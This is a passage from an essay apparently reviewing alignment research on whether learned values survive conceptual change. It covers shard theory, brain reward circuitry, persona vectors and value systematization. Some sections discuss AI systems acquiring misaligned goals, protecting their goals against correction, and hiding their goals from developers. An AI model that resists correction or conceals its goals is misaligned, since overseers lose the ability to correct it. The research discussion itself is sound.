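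Dingeto also found a case that no map could repair. One training objective pushed models' internal activity towards what could be reconstructed from it. Even newly trained probes then did worse, so information had disappeared, just as the difference between top and bottom disappeared when z replaced y. The models still predicted text as well as before, so their ordinary performance would not have revealed the loss.

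To prevent this, Dingeto trained simple readouts alongside the model, so that training penalised any change that made chosen content harder to read. In small models trained on artificial text, independent probes could then recover that content perfectly, and the models became only negligibly worse at prediction. A readout in use kept its concept in place, as the gardener's interest in weeds did. This is good evidence for part of Pope's argument, because it suggests that values involved in learning can shape the representation as well as follow it. However, Dingeto's readouts were given the correct answers throughout training.

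### A concept of evil that lasts

Most of these experiments involve fairly modest further training, but Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed a model through nearly all of its training. They used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers had published versions from many points in its training. They looked for *persona vectors*, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. Adding one to the activity while the model writes strengthens the trait.

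Vectors from as early as 0.22 percent of the way through pretraining could still steer the finished chat model, although their cosine with the corresponding directions at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3 (an angle of roughly 73°). In the toy example, a readout at that angle would register 30 percent of what it used to. That is weak, but a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions would register almost nothing. Vectors from later in training had stronger effects. Some traits took much longer to form than others. Evil was fully developed early on, while humour had barely appeared by the end of pretraining.

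This is closer to an ontological shift than anything in the probe studies, because the model learned almost everything about the world after these early vectors had formed. It supports Pope's claim that what a learner acquires early can stay usable as its concepts grow. But the model kept a representation of evil, a concept any model needs to predict stories with villains. When the developers later trained the model to favour some answers over others, the evil and sycophancy vectors still worked but had less effect on its behaviour, so the model had kept the concepts but become less likely to act on them.

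### When training ends

Pope himself has described an important difference between people and language models in when they receive reward. On the podcast AXRP in 2023, he said that both get most of their abilities from learning to predict what comes next, with a smaller amount of reward to direct them. But human reward circuitry supervises a person's thinking throughout life, while AI developers have usually added reward only at the end of training. He said it would be absurd for an animal's reward system to switch on only after childhood. He also pointed to work in which developers mixed in feedback about human preferences throughout pretraining, which he thought made language models more like the brain.

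Once developers stop training a language model, its weights no longer change, so it has no drift to correct. It can still work out new ideas during a long piece of reasoning, but it has to build them from features it already has, and its readouts stay the same. This resembles a person who keeps her everyday concepts and adds physics alongside them. In both cases, the new reasoning may use concepts that the existing values don't respond to.

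A system that keeps learning is a harder case. If its developers keep rewarding it for acting on the right values, its readouts can follow its concepts in the situations those rewards cover. But it might learn only by prediction, for instance by reading every new physics paper. As with fairness, prediction would reward it for keeping the concept of kindness but not for caring about kindness. It would then keep its values only if its readouts happened to stay aligned with its concepts, or if it could use its own earlier judgments to correct them.

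Pope's argument therefore removes the need for an evolved mechanism that detects and handles ontological crises, but not for a source of correction. He thinks reward circuitry, which people inherit, provides that correction throughout their lives. If a learner without such a source would lose its values as its concepts changed, his account of humans fits conditional convergence better than general convergence.

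## What evolution may have supplied

If a learner needs steady correction to keep its values while its concepts change, human reward circuitry provides it throughout life. But mice have reward circuitry too, and AI developers can easily write a simple reward function. For the special adaptation answer to hold, human reward circuitry, or the way it connects to learned concepts, would have to include something that keeps human values attached to the right things and that most capable learners would lack.

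### Why genes can't look up a concept

Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* counts against a special adaptation for keeping values through conceptual change. He points out that genes can't directly attach a value to a concept that forms during life in an unpredictable part of the brain. He thinks this applies to most concepts people care about, including their families, because concepts probably form in the cortex, which he thinks starts out more or less random.

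Sensory signals are different, because nerve fibres from the eye start in a predictable place. Turner accepts that genes could attach a simple detector for cute faces to these fibres and connect it to reward. He claims that inherited circuits have to be fairly simple, and that learning builds everything else on top of them.

One way round the obstacle is that concepts might form in predictable positions relative to one another, with edges in one area, shapes in the next and people somewhere beyond. Turner replies that people who are blind from birth use their brains very differently. A circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in a blind person's brain, yet blind people care about others. Pope adds that these people have no visual concepts at all, with no apparent effect on their morality. This is good evidence against circuits tied to a fixed place in the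 cortex, but weaker evidence against circuits tied to the senses, since blind people still hear voices and feel touch.

Turner first put the chance that he is wrong, and that genes do have access to several interesting mental events, at 4 percent, then 8, then 3. In October 2024 he raised it to 30 percent because of *gradient routing*, a training technique that confines what a network learns from certain data to a chosen part of the network. If brain development does something similar, genes might influence roughly where a concept forms. Turner says only that this seems possible, but his position is now much less firm than the essay's title.

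Pope's point about quantum mechanics also supports the view that keeping one's values through conceptual change is common to learning systems, since selection can't have prepared people for a discovery their ancestors never made. He concludes that such robustness is probably "strongly convergent across many types of learning processes".

### Finding a concept by example

A commenter on Turner's essay suggested how genes might pick out a concept without specifying where in the brain it will be. For example, they could encode rough versions of ten pictures of trees. Once the brain had developed, it could find the neurons that responded most strongly to those pictures and attach a value to those neurons. Genes could pick out death in a similar way, as what follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to do anything.

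A mechanism like this could also preserve a value through an ontological shift, because the brain could repeat the search with the same examples and attach the value to whatever now fits them. The commenter thinks people do something similar when physics makes them doubt free will, in that they review the cases they feel sure about and look for something in the new ontology that covers them all. But the commenter doubts the method would keep working for a mind with much stranger concepts than ours.

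Turner replied that ideas of this kind often seem plausible until someone tries them. Pope objected that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. He argued that if the aversion were inherited, children should acquire it as soon as they had the concept. He thinks people dislike death because it would get in the way of everything else they want. The commenter conceded that fear of death might come from other fears, but thought some of those were also abstract and might have an inherited basis.

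Birds certainly have a simpler mechanism. A newly hatched chick becomes attached to a large thing that moves around nearby, which is nearly always its parent. Another commenter explained this *imprinting* as "proxy matching", in which a crude inherited cue picks out roughly the right thing early in life and a learned concept then replaces the cue. The chick then follows its own parent and ignores other large moving things. If a human or a glider is there at the critical time, the chick may follow that instead.

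A commenter thought proxy matching could explain attraction, jealousy and empathy. Turner answered that a chick can see its parent, so imprinting doesn't require access to a hidden concept. But he couldn't think of a cue that would reliably indicate "someone is cheating me".

Both sides therefore accept that simple inherited signals shape learned values, but they disagree about how much these signals can influence abstract thought. How long the signals last also matters for ontological shifts. A cue that works for a few days after hatching can start a value but can't correct it years later.

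### Signals that a new theory leaves alone

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has described how inherited signals might keep correcting learned values. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts out random and learns during life. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of genetically specified circuits, including those that produce reward. Everything a person understands is in the learning subsystem, in an unlabelled form that the steering subsystem can't interpret. Yet the steering subsystem has to react when she understands that someone has insulted her.

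Byrnes's solution begins with crude detectors. One in the brainstem reacts to scuttling spiders, but it also reacts to centipedes and misses an odd-looking spider that keeps still. Circuits that he calls *short-term predictors* then learn which of a person's concepts go with the reaction. The predictors can then trigger the reaction themselves, which is why a person feels nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them.

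A short-term predictor is a value readout with a built-in source of correction. If the woman studies zoology and comes to think about spiders quite differently, her brainstem will still react to the same scuttling shapes, and the predictor can learn which of her new concepts go with the reaction. Nothing in her brain has to detect that her ontology has changed. Byrnes uses this mechanism to explain social instincts, but it would also reconnect values to concepts after an ontological shift, without breaking Turner's rule that inherited circuits must be simple.

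Caring about a friend requires a more complex mechanism. Byrnes suggests that detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that means "thinking of a conspecific" (another member of one's species). For a fraction of a second, this signal turns a person's attention away from her own bodily feelings. If her friend Zoe looks stressed, she then associates the feeling of stress active in her cortex with Zoe. A predictor that learned from her own feelings passes this on to the steering subsystem, which treats the feeling as Zoe's because the signal is on. The subsystem produces reward when a friend seems pleased and negative reward when a friend seems upset. It does the opposite for an enemy.

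In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes split the output of this circuit into four kinds of reward, called sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation. *Approval reward* comes from other people's feelings about oneself. A person's detectors react strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello, and whoever does so is usually thinking about that person at the time. So people learn to want others to feel good about them in particular. Byrnes thinks this explains much of why people seek status and follow norms.

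A commenter on *Social drives 2* agreed that approval could make people honest if their friends admire honesty. But the commenter doubted that approval could explain why people punish liars, since punishing liars earns approval only where others already admire those who punish.

Social status is a test case for Turner's argument because it is abstract. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that natural selection somehow gave people brains that reliably learn what high status is and want it. People even seek prestige on internet forums where they never see one another. Byrnes replied that the desire starts with faces and voices and then spreads to situations that resemble them in meaning. He doesn't think this would work for every concept; it couldn't make people want to spread their genes, for example. He also suspects that people may define "status"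 to fit whatever their approval reward makes them want, which would make the match between status and human desires look better than it is.

Other people's approval could help values survive a change of worldview. A student who stops believing in souls still has friends who are pleased when she is kind. But if she also leaves her church, she may want the approval of different people, and this may change her values even if no longer believing in souls does not.

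The circuit could also protect only some values. Byrnes argues that social instincts can respond directly to what another person seems to feel, but not to what she sees or thinks. The steering subsystem has a signal for goosebumps but none for saxophones, so it can't use the fact that Zoe is looking at a saxophone. Concern for a friend's feelings could therefore stay tied to such signals through almost any change in how a person understands physics. A wish to save souls or preserve a dying language would have to rely on approval or on other learned values.

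Byrnes describes the division of the brain, the detectors and the predictors as "rock-solid in my mind". He is less sure about how the brain reads other people's feelings, and he calls the particular social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". The May 2026 version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, still has "a sketch" in its subtitle. He doesn't know where the "thinking of a conspecific" signal is, but he suggests researchers could find the brainstem's face detector and check each place it sends signals. If they found no such signal, his explanation of compassion would be in serious doubt.

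### Older control systems in the body

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, was the critic who told Turner that much of the body's control circuitry is older than the cortex. In the discussion beneath Turner's essay, he pointed out that even organisms without neurons find food, avoid danger and reproduce. He made the same point to Pope about sex, which animals sought long before any of them had a concept of it.

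On Kulveit's account, the brain's older circuits already tracked hunger and sent signals about it to the newer parts, so genes only had to set "not hungry" as the target. They didn't need to pick out "food" among an animal's learned concepts, because the newer parts learn which things in the world are food as they learn to predict bodily signals. Kulveit thinks *interoception*, the sensing of one's own bodily state, connects most inherited goals to learned concepts.

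Kulveit gave the example that imagining a dangerous-looking stranger with a weapon makes a person's body react with fear. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed the older circuits, but the example doesn't provide the evidence he asked for. It shows that a thought can affect the body, which would also happen if the person had simply learned to associate weapons with harm.

For ontological shifts, however, learned associations may be enough. Hunger and fear feel the same whatever someone believes about matter. If Kulveit is right, a person's brain also has to predict these feelings using whatever concepts it has, so it ties new concepts to them as the person learns. Robustness would then depend partly on having a body whose needs stay much the same. A system that learned only to predict text would have nothing equivalent unless its developers added it.

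These bodily signals don't preserve every value in its old form. Someone who stops believing in ghosts may still feel frightened in a dark house for a while, but the fear will probably fade if nothing bad happens. The signals still keep her away from things that tend to hurt her, but she no longer counts ghosts among them.

### What heritability can show

In 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticised shard theory in *The heritability of human values* as a relatively "Blank Slate" theory that leaves too little to genes. The *heritability* of a trait is the share of the differences between people that genetic differences explain. To challenge the theory, Miller cites a 2015 analysis that combined studies of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins and found an average heritability of 0.49. Growing up in the same home usually made little difference. Political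 values are about 40 percent heritable, and researchers have also found some heritability in moral intuitions, religious belief and leaving a religion.

Miller also thinks Turner misunderstands evolution. Genes build hearts and retinas without any means of examining the finished organs, and the genes that build better organs spread. He argues that no complex organ could have evolved if evolution had to work backwards from the finished one.

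This doesn't quite answer Turner, whose argument is about how a brain develops. A heart forms in nearly the same place in every embryo, so other organs can connect to it. The concept of death has no such fixed place, so a gene would still need some way to attach fear to it, even if doing so would benefit the gene's carriers.

Miller's figures show that genes somehow influence values. Turner had answered a similar objection by pointing out that mathematical ability is heritable, although genes probably don't contain any mathematics. They might instead affect how certain brain regions learn or how their neurons first connect. A commenter on Miller's essay guessed that describing innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. If that guess is right, genes supply much more than a taste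 for sugar, but learning still supplies most of the detail.

Heritability is also the wrong measure for a trait that everyone shares. Almost all people are born with two arms, and many of those who have fewer lost one in an accident. The heritability of the number of arms is therefore low, even though genes make people grow arms. If every human inherited the same machinery for keeping values through conceptual change, twin studies would miss it too.

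Twin studies could detect inherited differences in how well people keep their values through conceptual change. Researchers could follow identical and fraternal twins who lose their faith and measure how much their other values change. If identical twins were much more alike in this than fraternal twins, genes would probably affect how robust people's values are, as well as which values they start with.

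### Changes that every child goes through

Our ancestors all went through large conceptual changes as children, though Pope is right that none of them had to cope with quantum mechanics. A baby learns that people still exist when they are out of sight. A child of about four learns that other people can have false beliefs. On Carey's account, an older child replaces her early concepts of life and death with biological ones.

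To a baby, her mother may at first be little more than a smell, a voice and a face. A few years later, the child understands her as a person with a past and opinions of her own. For most of human history, a child whose attachment lapsed each time her concept of her mother changed would have been in danger. Every generation of children goes through such changes, even without new scientific discoveries, so selection could have favoured whatever kept their attachments going.

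Machinery that evolved for the conceptual changes of childhood might also work for later ones. The immune system is a precedent, since it can make antibodies to artificial molecules that no animal had encountered before chemists made them. It does this by producing a huge variety of antibodies and multiplying the cells whose antibodies bind to the target. It is clearly an adaptation, and its success with new molecules shows only that it is a general one. Similarly, a student who keeps her values while learning quantum mechanics may be using a mechanism that evolved to preserve children's values as their concepts change.

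This shows only that selection had an opportunity. If ordinary learning with lifelong reward already keeps a child attached to her mother, selection did not need to add anything, and Pope's explanation is simpler. It would be supported if a learner with lifelong reward but no evolutionary history of childhood kept its early attachments through conceptual changes as large as a child's.

### Beetles and beer bottles

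Many animals respond to cues that are no longer reliable. In Western Australia in the early 1980s, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny like the females, but larger, and had small bumps near the base that resembled the females' dimpled surface. The biologist Niko Tinbergen had earlier shown that an oystercatcher would try to sit on an artificial egg much bigger than its own. Biologists call an exaggerated cue like this a *supernormal stimulus*. An *evolutionary trap* occurs when a changed environment makes a once useful response harmful. For example, mayflies lay their eggs on asphalt because it polarises light as water does.

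These cases show what can happen when an animal acts on a fixed cue with nothing to correct it. Researchers can learn less from them about ontological shifts, because the beetle responds to the new bottle using the same idea of a female it had before. To study ontological shifts in animals, they would need one that clearly reorganised its concepts and whose earlier goals they already knew.

The traps suggest how a value might go wrong if it depends on inherited cues for correction. Learning a new theory should do little damage because it doesn't change the cues, but a new object can trigger them directly. Someone can learn neuroscience and still respond to a smile as before, but she may also respond to a smile on a screen with nobody behind it. Byrnes has raised the possibility that people will become addicted to flattering digital friends.

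People's learned concepts can overrule the cue, a defence the beetle seems to lack. A man may cry when a character dies in a film, but he doesn't call an ambulance. The cues help to train a person's concepts, which in turn limit the cues' influence, and the combination is more robust than either arrangement would be alone.

### Whether empathy needs special machinery

Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and AI, argues that some empathy arises by default, without a special circuit. A learner that gets rewards will often learn a *reward model*, which predicts reward from its own representation of a situation. If the learner represents another creature's pain in much the same way as its own, the reward model will predict low reward for both. On this view, evolution's main contribution was to control empathy, for instance by weakening it towards rivals and prey.

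If Millidge is right, other learners with reward models might start to care about others without anyone designing them to. Their caring would also be partly protected from ontological shifts. When a woman learns that she is made of cells, she learns the same about her friend, so her representations of herself and her friend change together. The protection would be weaker for a learner that had little in common with those it cared about.

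However, further learning should wear the empathy away. Suppose a reward model scores a burn on the learner's own finger at −1 and a burn on a friend's finger at −0.8. Whenever the friend gets burned, the model predicts pain that the learner doesn't feel. If each error reduces the false prediction by a tenth, the score for the friend's burn will be only about −0.1 after 20 burns. A poor learner might never separate the two cases, but a good one would, since it needs to know whose finger is being burned. Default empathy should therefore fade as a learner becomes more capable, unless something prevents it.

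Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes a mechanism that would keep empathy from being unlearned. The predictor that an observer uses to read other people's feelings learns only while she is attending to her own bodily feelings. When she attends to Zoe, the predictor still produces an output but doesn't update, so it never learns that Zoe's burns are harmless to the observer. If the brain does work like this, Millidge could be right about what empathy develops from, but it would still survive because of an inherited rule about when to learn.

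Experiments on rats fit both views. Byrnes cites Márquez and colleagues (2015), who found that rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and Bartal and colleagues (2014), who found that rats freed only those trapped rats they felt friendly towards. Millidge would expect rats to show empathy if it comes with learning, while the selective helping suggests some further control. But Byrnes notes that the rats may not have been modelling anyone's feelings. Happy rats may squeak in a certain way that other rats find rewarding.

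A better test would use artificial learners with reward models and no social reward. Experimenters could check whether these learners gave up rewards to spare others harm, and whether they still did so after long training. The experimenters would also have to rule out the easier response of looking away, because a learner whose only goal is to stop representing pain can do that without helping anybody.

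### Eight billion examples of one design

Turner and Pope argued in 2022 that alignment researchers should pay much more attention to how people acquire their values. Humans are the only known beings with general intelligence and human-compatible values. They usually keep their values through ontological shifts, and some of them care about creatures with far less power than they have. Something must cause this, so researchers know there is a cause to find. They have no such assurance about a design that nobody has built.

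One critic objected that people may treat one another well partly because they have similar amounts of power. Others replied that people also care about those who have less power: many parents love their children, and some people give up meat for the sake of animals. Pope answers more broadly that researchers can't tell how far a mechanism will extend until they understand it. For example, the principles of bird flight also apply to aircraft that can lift a ton, though no living bird can.

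This is a good reason to study humans. Human robustness shows that at least one kind of learner can keep its values through conceptual change, but not how common this is among possible learners. There are more than eight billion people, but they share one basic brain design and one set of reward systems, so for this purpose they are much closer to a single example than to eight billion.

Even that one example may not be a fair sample. Suppose that either one in three workable designs is robust or only one in a million is. If evolution had arrived at the human design at random, its robustness would favour the first possibility by a factor of more than 300,000. But if having values that last through childhood helped people have surviving children, natural selection would have produced a robust design however rare such designs were. Humans would then be about equally likely to be robust under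 either possibility, so their robustness would be almost no evidence for one over the other.

Differences between people provide a little evidence. Blind people show that robust values don't require a standard set of concepts. Studying people with unusually weak social feelings but ordinary intelligence would test the role of reward circuitry more directly. If their values changed more than other people's after the same change of belief, as Gillis would expect, that would support the view that humans have a special adaptation for keeping their values.

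Pope could reply that the human brain shares the features that matter with many AI systems, because both learn mainly by prediction, with some reward to direct them. If that combination is enough to preserve values through conceptual change, people belong to a large class of learners that keep their values. But people also have bodies, childhoods and a steering subsystem that never switches off, and studying humans alone can't show which of these are necessary.

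## What happens when old values do not settle new cases

A learner can get all the correction it needs and still meet a case that its values don't cover. For example, a friend's smiles can keep a woman attached to that friend even as her ideas about people change, but they won't help her choose if someone makes two perfect copies of the friend and she can save only one.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives an example in *Science-informed normativity* (2022). An egoist cares only about her own pleasure, and a hedonic utilitarian cares equally about everyone's. Both come to accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. On this view, a woman of 30 is the same person as the woman of 70 she will become only to the extent that they share memories, plans and character traits. The utilitarian changes little, because he never needed to know whose pleasure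 it was. But the egoist no longer has a concept of a single "future self", so she has to decide how much to count the pleasure of people who are partly her.

Her old values settle only the extremes. Someone who is entirely her counts fully, and someone who isn't her at all counts for nothing. If w(d) is the weight she gives to a person who is her to degree d, then w(1) = 1 and w(0) = 0. Suppose she can have 4 units of pleasure next year or 10 units at the age of 70, and that the woman next year is her to degree 0.95 and the woman at 70 to degree 0.3. If she weights pleasure by degree, the 4 units are worth 3.8 and the 10 units are worth 3, so she chooses the 4. If she gives full weight to anyone who is her to a degree above 0.2, she chooses the 10.

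She could argue for waiting because she has always cared fully about herself at 70. But she cared that much because she thought the old woman would be entirely her. She now has to choose between keeping the old verdict and keeping the reason behind it, which she has never had to do before.

Ngo expects a reasonable egoist to give some weight to people who are partly her, which would bring her closer to the utilitarian. Similar values can also diverge. He imagines two people who make large sacrifices to avoid coercing others, and who both come to think of a mind as a group of subagents with different concerns. One keeps forcing himself to do his duty, because he objected only to coercing other people. The other decides that making oneself feel guilty is also coercion, and puts less moral pressure on herself.

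An agent can always translate its old values by pretending that the old ontology is still true and acting on them. Ngo has to exclude this translation as unreasonable, or people could get almost any result from a conceptual change. Yet it is close to what Dai thinks people do when they learn physics. Ngo hopes that decision theory will narrow down what counts as reasonable, because an agent with inconsistent preferences may accept a series of bets that is certain to lose it money. But many different values pass this test. For example, an egoist's concern for her later selves could fall by 1 percent a year or by 5 percent, and she would be consistent over time in either case.

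Similarly, AI developers can't tell from a system's good behaviour in training how it will extend its values to new cases. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that AI systems with very different motivations would all behave in ways that training rewards. Possible motivations include a bundle of context-specific habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal.

### A preference for simpler values

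In *Value systematization* (2023), Ngo describes one way an agent could choose among translations. The agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. It starts from its values and its model of the world, and the result depends on how it balances simplicity against *conservatism*, Ngo's word for preserving existing values and goals. He thinks utilitarians put far more weight on simplicity than most people do.

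Ngo judges simplicity relative to the concepts an agent already uses, so an ontological shift can change which values are simple. "My pleasure" was simple for the egoist to want when she thought of the world as made up of separate people. Once she thinks of identity as a matter of degree, she needs a formula for w to specify "my pleasure", while "pleasure" is just as simple as before. If she cared enough about simplicity, she would become a utilitarian without hearing any argument for caring about others.

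In AI systems, the same starting value could develop into very different goals. Ngo suggests that a system trained to be obedient and moral might adopt the goal of bringing about whatever people would have wanted under ideal conditions. A system that learned obedience together with a habit of appearing trustworthy might adopt the goal of getting high reward. He thinks systematisation is the most plausible way for advanced AI systems to acquire broad, misaligned goals, though he acknowledges that the idea is very speculative. Values can also become narrower. A system that pursues resources in general may come to pursue only money if money is the only resource in its later training.

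Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the essay that an agent has no reason to make the change. An agent that values X, Y and Z will still value them after noticing that a simpler value, W, would generate all three. It might use W as a shortcut, but it would check the results against X, Y and Z. Only a strong desire for simplicity could make it switch. He argues that humans reason about "people" because that is easier than reasoning about Alice and Bob separately, then gradually come to value the shortcut itself because they forget why they adopted it.

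Ngo replied that the old values are often not defined well enough to check anything against. Someone who values honesty may have no settled view of what counts as a lie until she finds a broader principle. Ngo and Ruthenis also argued about an agent that wants a particular gear to keep turning. Ruthenis said that learning what the gear does in the whole machine would not change what the agent wants. Ngo answered that the gear might repair itself, gradually replacing its atoms. There would then be no clear line between this gear and another, and "whichever gear moves the piston" might be a much simpler thing to value.

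Ruthenis's objection applies mainly where the agent's model of what it values is correct, and he treats ontological crises as a separate matter. If the old concept has broken down, the agent can't simply keep it. The agent's preference for simplicity also doesn't have to be strong, because when two translations fit all the old verdicts equally well, even a slight preference will decide between them.

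Other commenters doubted that people systematise their values for reasons that would apply to AI. Dai asked why a conflict between values needs fixing, since people usually go with whichever feels stronger at the time. He suggested that people simplify morality partly because moral philosophers gain status from elegant theories, and partly because simple values are easier to display to others. Another commenter thought mostly modern, educated Westerners did this. Kulveit thought it was part of the ordinary way the mind constantly adjusts its more abstract and more concrete expectations to one another. He suspected that in many self-described utilitarians, the verbal part of the mind has adopted the theory and is in conflict with the rest.

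If these commenters are right, most learners won't rebuild their whole morality around one principle. Ngo himself expects AI systems to systematise less than people do, because brains have less capacity and data and so need simplicity more. But training neural networks is known to favour simple solutions, and developers often add methods that strengthen this tendency. So it probably affects how most trained systems extend their values to new cases, even if it rarely overturns their old values.

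### Negotiation between shards

Pope's account gives existing values more control. Suppose a man has shards against stealing and killing, and has to choose a charity. These shards don't help him choose, so he considers adopting utilitarianism. Utilitarianism ranks the charities, but it also applies to theft and killing, and might recommend robbing a rich neighbour to pay for famine relief.

Pope describes what follows as a negotiation. The man looks for situations in which the new value would conflict with his old ones. When he finds one, he can change the new value to remove the conflict, restrict it to questions about charity, or give it up. Pope thinks moral philosophy is essentially this process. He expects something like it in any system that learns from complicated rewards in a complicated environment, since such a system will have internal conflicts to manage.

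The procedure protects the old verdicts, at least in the situations the learner thinks to check. It does much less to settle new cases, because the old shards don't favour any answer there. Of two people with the same feelings about theft and killing, one might consider utilitarianism and the other a duty to one's neighbours, and both candidates might pass every test. The first person would then buy malaria nets for strangers abroad and the second would support the local food bank, and neither would have gone against an earlier value. The outcome depends on which candidate comes up first and which conflicts the learner happens to imagine.

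Ngo is also less confident that old values will keep their influence. Someone who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it is useful. In shard theory's terms, a coalition of shards has left the honesty shard with almost no influence.

Pope's claim that most learners would negotiate in this way is plausible for those that can imagine a situation and notice how they would react to it. He bases the claim on how such systems learn and offers no experimental evidence. A simpler learner might just act on its strongest response each time.

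### Protecting a goal in advance

An agent that expects a conceptual change can act before it happens. A religious student about to study philosophy might promise her family that she will keep volunteering at the hospital whatever she comes to believe. She judges her future conduct by her present values, so she prefers plans in which she keeps acting on them. Similarly, an agent that wants diamonds can predict that there will be fewer diamonds if it stops wanting them, so it has a reason to avoid anything that would make it lose that desire.

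This requires an agent that plans far ahead, understands that learning could change its values, and can do something about it. The agent doesn't need a special desire for stability. Many capable planners would meet these conditions, but a mouse would not, and neither would an AI system whose developers fully controlled its training.

Even a very capable agent can protect its goal only against changes it can describe. Foresight also doesn't help if the present goal is ambiguous, such as a corridor agent's goal of standing in the third of four squares. Protecting a goal in advance is therefore a good defence against losing it or drifting far from it, but a poor one when the goal doesn't settle a new case. Developers may also not want agents to do this, because an agent that protects its goals will also resist having them corrected.

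### Asking people

Armstrong has proposed that AI systems get the missing information from people. He calls the problem *concept extrapolation*, meaning the extension of a concept or goal from the narrow situations where a system learned it to wider ones. The system works out several extensions that fit its training examples, looks for cases where they give different results, and asks a person about those cases. The coin robot could keep both of its definitions of a coin, find that they differ over arcade tokens, and ask its owner about the tokens.

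A person's answers to ten questions can pick out one extension of their values from 1,024 candidates, if each answer rules out half of those that remain. This works only if the right extension is among the candidates and the person has an answer to each question. The egoist could not tell an AI system how much her partial successors should count, because she doesn't know.

People also mean different things by the same word. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a talk about finding out what people value, gives honesty as an example. One person checks how a statement feels as she says it and whether she can fully endorse it. Another asks whether listeners might take his words as a stronger claim than he intended. A third tries to back up her claims with rigorous methods. The speaker treats these as three separate values. If an AI system asked whether a carefully researched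 but misleading sentence was honest, the second person would probably say no, while the third might see nothing wrong with it. So the outcome depends on whom the system asks as well as which cases it asks about.

Children do something similar when they ask a parent whether a white lie counts as a lie. But a learner won't ask such questions just because it is good at learning. It has to treat other people's answers as evidence about what it should value, and developers would have to build or train that into an AI system.

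### Soares's objection to the diamond shard

In 2022, Turner applied shard theory to Yudkowsky's diamond problem. He proposed rewarding an agent for approaching diamonds, perhaps 50 to 1,000 times, so that it developed a strong diamond shard. The agent would acquire other shards too. He expected the diamond shard to keep influencing the agent's plans as the agent became more capable.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers first posed the problem, thought the plan would fail. He argued that an agent trained only on diamonds would not learn to think, and that training it on harder tasks would reward other things, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The agent might also end up valuing glittering things rather than diamonds, or being near diamonds rather than there being more of them.

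Soares's main objection is that when the agent reflects on all these shards, the result depends very sensitively on how it resolves the conflicts between them. Most people probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one after another, but a person can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices the inconsistency might conclude that she should care about people she can't see, or that she should care no more about the people in front of her than she does about distant ones. The stronger feeling doesn't always win, either. A man may loudly enjoy mocking his political opponents and feel only faintly uneasy about it, yet the unease may be what survives reflection. Soares found no argument in Turner's proposal that the agent would settle on maximising diamonds.

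Turner agreed that reflection seems sensitive in some ways, but he thought the agent's diamond values should survive for the straightforward reason that losing them would lead to fewer diamonds. He also asked why an interest in glitter should replace the interest in diamonds rather than exist alongside it. He agreed that the right shard might not form and considered this one of the main ways the plan could fail, though he thought fairly simple measures might prevent it.

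Turner's answer relies on the agent protecting its goals in advance, but the same reasoning applies to every other shard. For example, a shard that values glitter would also favour keeping that value, because giving it up leads to less glitter. If all the shards favour plans that preserve them, the result depends on how strong each one is and how the agent settles their conflicts, as Soares said. The argument also doesn't help with an ambiguous case such as carbon-14, where a shard could keep its full strength whether or not it counted the new case as something it values.

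Turner and Soares also disagree about what would count as success. Turner would be content with an agent that had a powerful diamond shard among others. Soares thinks the point of the problem is to build something that definitely optimises for one simple target, so an agent that makes a decent amount of diamond while spending much of its resources on other things would not solve it. Another critic allowed that value formation might be as robust as Turner hopes, but asked how anyone could find that out beforehand.

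### The cost of keeping a bad goal

If keeping a goal through conceptual change takes effort, a misaligned AI system has to make that effort too. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* bases much of its case on this. An agent that keeps wanting paperclips has to translate "paperclip" into the terms of each new physical theory, and it has to treat paperclips as its ultimate goal even after it learns that the goal was an accident of training. It also has to refuse changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable. It may have to do all this while competing with agents that value intelligence and power for their own sake. According to the essay, those agents should win because they have less to translate.

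It doesn't estimate how much of an agent's resources translation takes, which matters a great deal. Suppose the paperclip agent uses 1 percent of its resources for translation, so that it grows by 9.9 percent a year while its rival grows by 10 percent. After a century the rival would be only about 10 percent larger, a gap the paperclip agent could easily overcome with a small head start. "Power" and "intelligence" are also fairly abstract concepts, so an agent that pursues them must do some translating too.

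The author accepts as the strongest objection that an agent with a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, might need to win only once. It could get far enough ahead to eliminate its competitors and then keep its goal. The author replies that staying in control would remain very hard, so greater intelligence would still be an advantage. But an agent could become more intelligent in order to make more paperclips. The author grants this, but argues that agents that value intelligence for its own sake will hold up better over time.

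Several readers thought the essay argued against a position that nobody held. One replied that the effort of keeping goals through ontological shifts is "basically the core of the orthodox alignment-looks-hard worldview". The author did not dispute this, but was surprised that people who stress the difficulty for good goals set it aside for bad ones. Another reader answered that the orthogonality thesis concerns which minds a designer could build, not which ones would emerge from competition.

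Even if good and bad goals are equally hard to keep through conceptual change, that doesn't make advanced AI much safer. Developers need a system to keep one particular set of values, or something close to it. A system that starts with the goal of making paperclips and drifts could end up with any of a huge number of other goals, few of which would be good for people. The essay doesn't claim otherwise, and its author doesn't expect peaceful coexistence. An aligned system might have one advantage, because it could ask its developers about a difficult case, while a system hiding its goals would risk revealing them by asking.

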